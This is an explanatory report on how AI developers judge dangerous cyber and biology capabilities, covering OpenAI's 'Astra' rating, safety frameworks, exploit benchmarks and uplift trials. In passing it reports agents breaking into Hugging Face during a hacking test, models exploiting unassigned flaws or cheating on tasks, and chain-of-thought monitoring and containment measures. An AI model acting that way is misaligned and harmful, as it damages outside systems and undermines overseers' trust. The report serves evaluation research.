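On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release. A White House official described this as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

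OpenAI isolated its test environments, paused non-compliant work, strengthened the encryption of Astra's weights and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and alert security staff to risky actions. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

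In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many other uses of Astra. Astra's possible rating was only part of the reason for the slowdown. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

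OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the grounds, and the system card adds detail. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

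The most relevant evidence came from tests on real software, because a model must be able to attack hardened targets to be rated Critical. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They could step in to check safety and validate results, but not to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

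This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the definition of Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first requires exploits for "many" hardened systems and requires the model to work "without human intervention". The second requires the model to carry out a new attack strategy from only a general aim, and doesn't require many targets. OpenAI's explanation of the rating follows the first condition, but these tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also said that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to meet than "without human intervention". It also fits the browser test better, since people had to notice that the first target was too weak and send Astra back.

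When OpenAI announced the rating, it named no outside organisation that had confirmed it. The system card, published with the release on 3 September, included results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular therefore confirmed a large increase in ability, but not the part of the definition that separates Critical from High. Irregular's targets may have been harder than OpenAI's, or Astra may have had less computing time than in OpenAI's tests.

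Another OpenAI rating shows how hard that line is to see from outside. In August, the company rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, although its researchers had used the model to find two V8 flaws that an attacker could chain to escape Chrome's sandbox (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). A sandbox escape was also among the grounds for rating Astra Critical. The difference may be that Astra worked largely alone, but an outsider can't be sure without knowing how much help the researchers gave GPT-5.6-Cyber.

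### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

Developers had rated models as a precaution before. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, which include request filters and tighter security for the weights, without having established that the model needed them. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was preparing as if every new model might reach High in cybersecurity, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*. Its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

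In all three cases, the developer applied the safeguards for the higher level and released the model. "Cannot rule out" had a different effect on Astra because, if a model is Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards for that level. A model that only might be Critical doesn't trigger the halt. OpenAI must still start work on safeguards for any model likely to cross a threshold, and apply additional ones during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

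OpenAI did more than this minimum in August, but it also continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls. When it rated Astra Critical 25 days later, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so the rule requiring a halt never had to operate by itself. A developer can avoid that rule by leaving a model in the "cannot rule out" category until the safeguards are ready. The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI acted in bad faith, since it had run more tests in the meantime and delayed parts of the work.

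The phrase also doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability, so a strict reader could say they never completely rule out any danger. OpenAI found enough doubt to treat Astra as High in biology, but not enough to treat it as Critical. That may be sensible, but the company hasn't published a probability threshold for such decisions. Nor have its competitors, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the 12 companies it studied defined acceptable risk by combining probability with severity.

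A precautionary rating reduces the number of missed dangers but increases the number of false alarms. It is also less informative, because "High" can mean either that the developer has shown that the system has a dangerous ability or that the developer has not been able to rule it out.

### How the wording of a threshold decides a rating

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors who wanted chemical or biological weapons. It also judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's upper threshold for such weapons. The two judgements are compatible because CB-2 concerns novel weapons, so a model could give a well-resourced group a great deal of help with a known weapon without reaching it.

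The result might well have been different under Anthropic's 2025 policy, whose upper threshold concerned help to a moderately resourced state programme. A model that significantly helps well-resourced groups would probably also help such a programme, which has more gaps to fill. Anyone comparing ratings from different years therefore has to check whether the threshold has changed. A customer or regulator who saw only the rating, "below the upper threshold", would also miss the more worrying part of what Anthropic found.

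### Reasons to rate too low and too high

A developer that rates its own product has a conflict of interest. The usual worry is that it will rate a model too low, because a lower rating means fewer safeguards and a faster release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that AI companies mostly lack it.

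Competition can also weaken safeguards without anyone changing a rating. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's new framework, the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that experts were split over the changes. OpenAI says it would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming the rival's release and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It says it would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

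Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026, when it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In a passage quoted by Axios, it argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. The argument has some force if rivals would continue, but every company can make it about the others, so it could excuse all of them from pausing.

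A developer also has reasons to rate a model too high. A Critical rating is free publicity for a company that sells hacking tools to defenders, since it implies that the product can do things no earlier model could. It might also help the company gain influence with governments. When OpenAI first announced its concerns about Astra, the Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and a developer with a supposedly unprecedented model would be an obvious adviser.

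The best reply to the suspicion that OpenAI rated Astra Critical only for attention is that the rating had drawbacks for the company. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, used computing power for monitoring, and accepted that its safeguards would interrupt some harmless tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work. A company that wanted only attention could have published the test results without calling the model Critical. Irregular's results also make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the improvement.

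However, developers have less reason to avoid the top rating if they can restrict a model's riskiest abilities and still sell it, and they may even come to welcome the rating. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. In November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and promised to extend access within weeks from selected customers to everyone approved for Daybreak Red, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

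Other things being equal, ratings that cost a developer money deserve more trust than ratings that save it money. By that standard, the finding that Astra is Critical in hacking is more credible than the finding that it is not Critical in biology. The biology finding spared OpenAI further safeguards, and it depended on thresholds that the company called preliminary.

### When the developer can change the rules

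Developers can also change the framework that produces the rating. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its work. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and left persuasion to other company policies.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers "harmful manipulation", a risk for which the Preparedness Framework sets no High or Critical threshold. A model can therefore lack a danger rating for an ability that OpenAI assesses to meet its legal obligations.

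In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. But when it made its first Critical rating, for Astra, it still linked to that edition. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced that it would revise the framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

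On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for the research, internal use and release stages of its models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has got online. For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These containment measures would not make a mistaken danger rating more accurate.

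### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI measured what such documents commit companies to. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with the four areas weighted equally. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

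Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the version that replaced it.

Some of the individual marks are more useful than the totals for judging danger ratings. OpenAI received 90% both for its plans to bring out a model's full ability in tests and for its advisory group. But it received 0% for internal audit and 25% for letting outsiders replicate its evaluations, where Anthropic received 50%. On numerical thresholds, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful, which leaves the company to decide after it has seen the results.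 Vague wording may also protect a company legally, since California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

These marks measure written promises, so a company can score well for detailed promises it breaks, or badly for a short document despite having careful staff. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share its evaluation results. The marks also depend on the criteria the researchers chose. They gave Meta 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

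None of the 12 companies had promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference, so all of them scored 0% on that criterion.

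## Benchmarks and simulated attacks

Most of the numbers behind a hacking rating come from tests that a computer can mark. These tests follow the stages of an attack. In the simplest, a model looks for software flaws that people have already found. In a harder one, it is given a flaw and must build a working exploit. In the most realistic, it must move through a simulated computer network (a cyber range) until it controls all of it.

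Exam designers distinguish three kinds of validity, and a hacking test can lack any of them. Content validity is how well the tasks cover what matters. A test that includes only browser flaws has low content validity if the feared attack is on a power station. Construct validity is how far the score reflects the intended ability rather than something else, such as memory of the answer. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts what the model would do outside the test, for example against a company with its own security team.

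### Finding known flaws again

Anthropic runs its own models on a test it built called CVE Rediscovery. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of software flaws. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Because the test covers so many flaws, chance could shift Mythos 5.2's score by only about 1.4 percentage points either way.

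The sample is large, but it leaves out the flaws that researchers and their tools have missed, which are the ones an attacker needs for a zero-day exploit. A model may also have memorised the old flaws, because their descriptions and repairs are on the internet, where developers collect training data. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, gave this as a large part of their reason for testing Mythos Preview on undiscovered flaws instead. A count of rediscovered flaws also ignores false reports, which attackers and defenders have to spend time checking.

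Mythos 5.2 scores eight points higher than Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery, but Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models perform about equally on its other evaluations. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5.2 is the more dangerous model.

CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws, makes the search easier by giving the model a description of each flaw and the unrepaired code. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025) found that agents sometimes triggered a different flaw by accident. Mythos Preview scored 83%, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI suspects in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that scores at this level are already near the maximum. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and the prompt does not make clear that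 only the described flaw counts. The best models cause some kind of crash in over 95% of the tasks, so part of the gap between their scores and 100% may depend on how they interpret the instructions.

In another test, Anthropic gives a model about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, without pointing it to any flaw, and grades the worst crash it can cause on a five-level scale. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets. All ten were fully patched, so the model could not have succeeded by remembering a flaw that someone had already repaired.

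### Building an exploit for a given flaw

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. It uses 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It must run code on the target with privileges it should not have, and prove it has done so by fetching a secret value called a flag. Another AI model reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

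University researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on it and helped with some of the runs. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 157 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5. The conditions were not quite equal. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic account of the same runs, describes the prompts as identical. A single Claude judge marked Mythos Preview's exploits, while two judges marked those of most other models. When people checked 58 exploits, they found that the Claude judge had wrongly accepted two that used unrelated flaws. Errors at that rate could explain only a few tasks of Mythos Preview's 37-task lead. The effect of the extra instructions is unknown.

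Later scores are higher, but the test conditions have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with no time limit, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives figures from June 2026. OpenAI has also reportedly scored its two later Cyber models.

| Model | ExploitGym score | Conditions or origin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Original paper, two hours |
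| Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Original paper, two hours, run by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, no time limit |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | Reported OpenAI result |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, no time limit |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Reported OpenAI result |

GPT-5.5 appears twice, and its second score is almost double its first. A longer time limit may be part of the reason, since OpenAI's notes refer to a limit of six hours instead of two. GPT-5.5-Cyber also scores seven points higher than its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Either the newer model is worse at writing exploits or OpenAI changed how it ran the test, and the percentages aren't enough to tell which. A developer that compared a new model's score with an old threshold could likewise mistake a change in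 the test for a change in the model's ability.

The main ExploitGym results also come from targets where standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory, were switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with these defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Most of the exploits would therefore have failed against an ordinary, properly configured machine.

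Failures can also understate what a model can do. Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, and the records show that Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Their scores partly reflect persistence and willingness, which a user might change with a better prompt. The benchmark also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, and each model had only one attempt per task. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it was still solving new tasks near the end.

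ExploitBench keeps the defences on but covers only V8. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, divided the route to a full exploit into 16 capabilities that a program can check one by one, so a model gets credit for partial progress without an AI judge. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in runs by Anthropic. Lee and Brumley verified the transcripts of those runs.

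Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months later, but scored 39.0% on OpenAI's newer set of V8 flaws. Astra may have done better on ExploitBench partly because it remembered the flaws. But the newer set counts only full code execution, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws in it may not allow that, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much Astra remembered.

### Two flaws behind 181 Firefox exploits

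Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview shows how a large number of successes can come from very few flaws. Anthropic and Mozilla had used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then built a test from the crashes. According to the Mythos Preview system card, the model received crashes in 50 categories and had to build an exploit that copied a secret to another folder, which JavaScript in a browser cannot normally do. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in all, and scored each trial 1 for full code execution, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for no progress.

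Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built working exploits in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had built two exploits in several hundred attempts. If the 250 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's full success rate would run from about 67% to 78%.

The trials were not independent. Anthropic found that almost every successful run used the same two flaws, even when the trial had started from a different category of crash, because the model could see all the crashes and kept choosing the best two flaws to develop. Anthropic then repeated the test without crashes from those flaws. Across the tests, Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws to run code, while Opus 4.6 used only one, and did so unreliably.

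*Firefox 147*, a web summary that puts numbers to the system card's charts, gives the rate of full code execution in the repeat test as 4.4%. Its figure for the original test matches the count of 181 exactly, but nothing in Anthropic's written account confirms the 4.4%, so that figure is less certain. The summary also reports at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, compared with 84.0% in the original test. If the repeat-test figures are right, Mythos Preview could still make progress in most trials but could rarely finish an exploit. A developer would therefore see a large drop in success only if it didn't count partial control.

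Although the test has 50 categories, Mythos Preview's 72.4% depends almost entirely on two flaws, so it doesn't show that the model can exploit about seven in ten Firefox flaws. This is a failure of content validity. The test also combines two skills, choosing a promising flaw and exploiting it. Sonnet 4.6 did better after the testers removed the two most exploitable flaws, which should not happen in a test of exploit-building alone. Anthropic's explanation, based on a few transcripts, is that Sonnet 4.6 recognised those two as promising but could not exploit them, and without them it spent its effort on others where it had more success.

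A good argument for leaving the two flaws in is that a real attacker also looks for the easiest way in and needs only one, so recognising it is a dangerous skill. The original test is the relevant one for someone still running Firefox 147, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do against the next version, which has neither flaw. The test also removed the browser's process sandbox, which a real attack would have needed a further exploit to escape.

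Other evidence suggests that Mythos's ability was not limited to two lucky finds. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in a different exercise, Mythos started from 18 Firefox security patches and built 8 working exploits. Anthropic was right to conclude that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. The size of the gap, 181 successes to two, is much less reliable than its direction. Anthropic still included the Firefox test among the evaluations for its 5.1 models in September 2026.

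### Crossing a simulated network

A single exploit is seldom enough for an attacker, who usually has to move from one machine to another, collecting passwords and permissions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test this. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

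*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range in AISI's own runs, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and for GPT-5.5, which finished in 3 of 10.

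AISI published these counts without confidence intervals. If the attempts are independent, the exact binomial method gives wide ones.

| Model | Completed runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the counts on this range are weak evidence that the later version was better. AISI's results on a second range, an industrial network called "Cooling Tower", also support the claim. The first version never finished it, and the later one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

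Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. Each attack began with the intruder already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that the results could not establish whether it could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires success against hardened or well-defended targets, so even completing a range in all ten attempts would not show that a model had reached it. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

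A failure on a range needs to be interpreted just as carefully. "Cooling Tower" is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. It never reached the industrial systems, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking them. The computing limit also affected the result, because the model was still making progress when it used up the 100 million tokens (chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that AISI allowed per attempt.

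More recent results come from CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios built by Irregular. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported average success rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Irregular confirmed that results from different developers are comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later reported success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests Irregular ran with OpenAI's cooperation. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. An attacker who can retry would care more about how many scenarios Astra can complete than about its 59% success rate, though ten scenarios are a small sample of possible attacks.

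Irregular also tested narrower skills, including evasion, which matters when someone is watching the network and which an undefended range does not test. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but their evasion scores were nearly the same, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Astra's gains in attacking networks may therefore help less where defenders are active.

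### How scoring changes the result

Testers have to decide whether to count an exploit that uses a different flaw from the one assigned. In ExploitGym, counting every captured flag raises Mythos Preview from 157 tasks to 226 and GPT-5.5 from 120 to 210, so the gap between them shrinks from 37 tasks to 16. Wang and colleagues prefer the stricter count because it compares models on the same flaws and excludes shortcuts such as known exploits for old software. For a danger rating, the looser count is often more relevant, because an attacker can use any exploit that works. In some runs, the model abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end, searched the code for another and used that to break in.

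Cheating raises the same problem in tests of general software work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Counting cheated runs as successes can overstate the model's ability, while counting them as failures can understate it, because the model might have been able to do the work without cheating. A developer with a threshold of, say, 40 hours could therefore rate the model above or below it using the same runs.

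Time horizons are especially sensitive to such choices when a model can do nearly everything in the test. Testers estimate a horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If the model rarely fails, there is little data to show where its ability ends, so reclassifying a few runs can change the estimate a lot. AISI has this problem with its own hacking tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, but only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

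AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in this test, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but it understates what the new ones can do, which a developer needs to know when deciding on access.

A limit on the number of turns had a similar effect in OpenAI's test with recent V8 flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but OpenAI reports in a footnote that it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the first score and about 3.4 times the second.

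Scoring can even put models in the wrong order. One OpenAI test gives models points for finding severe flaws, proving that they can be exploited and describing them in a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for hacking, scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. A good report matters to a customer who has to repair the flaw, but an attacker doesn't need one.

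### What saturation does to a threshold

Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. Anthropic used 35 of them, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts. Scores can rise quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

The highest achievable score on ExploitGym may be well below 100%. Its designers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60% to 70% of its flaws allow code execution, even with the defences off. If so, Astra's 42.4% is between 61% and 71% of the maximum, and GPT-6 Cyber's reported 48.5% is between 69% and 81%.

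This can make an indicative threshold too high or too low to be useful. If a developer set its threshold on ExploitGym at 75%, no model could reach it, however dangerous, so the test would clear them all. All the strongest models would reach a threshold of 80% on Cybench, so it could not separate a model that needs High safeguards from one that needs Critical ones.

Saturation can also hide a difference between a restricted model and a publicly available one. Some people dismissed the concern about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that many of these benchmarks were nearly saturated, and that some of the comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence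 interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the benchmarks support a lead for Mythos Preview but leave its size uncertain.

Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but they then have to know which tasks are hard for a model. Irregular's FrontierCyber test groups 226 challenges on real systems by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Small differences are unreliable because the groups contain different challenges. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved some Hard challenges despite failing most of the Easy ones, which should worry anyone who treats failure on easier tasks as a safety margin.

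## Trials of what people can do with a model's help

A model used for hacking can carry out much of an attack itself, so testing the model alone comes close to measuring the danger. Making a biological weapon still requires a person to grow the cells and handle the virus. The lower thresholds for biological weapons therefore concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

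A question-and-answer test doesn't measure what a person can do with a model's help. Such tests have also become less useful to developers, because AI systems now get nearly perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge and clearly beat human experts, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. To measure directly how much a model helps people, known as uplift, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without one, give both groups the same tasks, and compare the results.

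### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without request filters, so the trial tested their ability and not their safeguards. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI models.

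Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. They began by measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth (cell culture), to assemble two rings of DNA from fragments (molecular cloning), and to produce a harmless virus in cells. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and made them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

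The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. Most of the other percentages in this table are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
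| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the group with models succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the groups are no longer strictly random. The group with models also did better on 21 of 22 steps within the tasks, which suggests that the models helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish.

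### What four successes against five can exclude

Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. Two more in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than 2.5 times its level without them. In percentage points, the interval runs from a decrease of 9.9 to an increase of 6.9.

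That is enough to rule out the gain most specialists expected. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group's median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

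The trial can't rule out a smaller gain that would still matter. Because so few people succeeded, its statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) was low. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each task and the skill of each participant. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They put the probability that the models help at all at 85.5%. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so its results deserve less weight than planned ones. The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for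 the whole core sequence, so multiplying 1.4 across three tasks to get a near-threefold gain would be wrong.

The most likely explanation for these results is that the model helped participants modestly. A developer shouldn't cite the trial as proof that the model doesn't help, just as it shouldn't treat ten failed runs as proof that a model can't do a task.

### Why written plans and laboratory work give different answers

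The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it examined.

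Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that, in internal tests, Opus 4 was more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. But Anthropic also found that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The groups were small, so the tests could establish only a large effect. With ten people in each group, the average scores must differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

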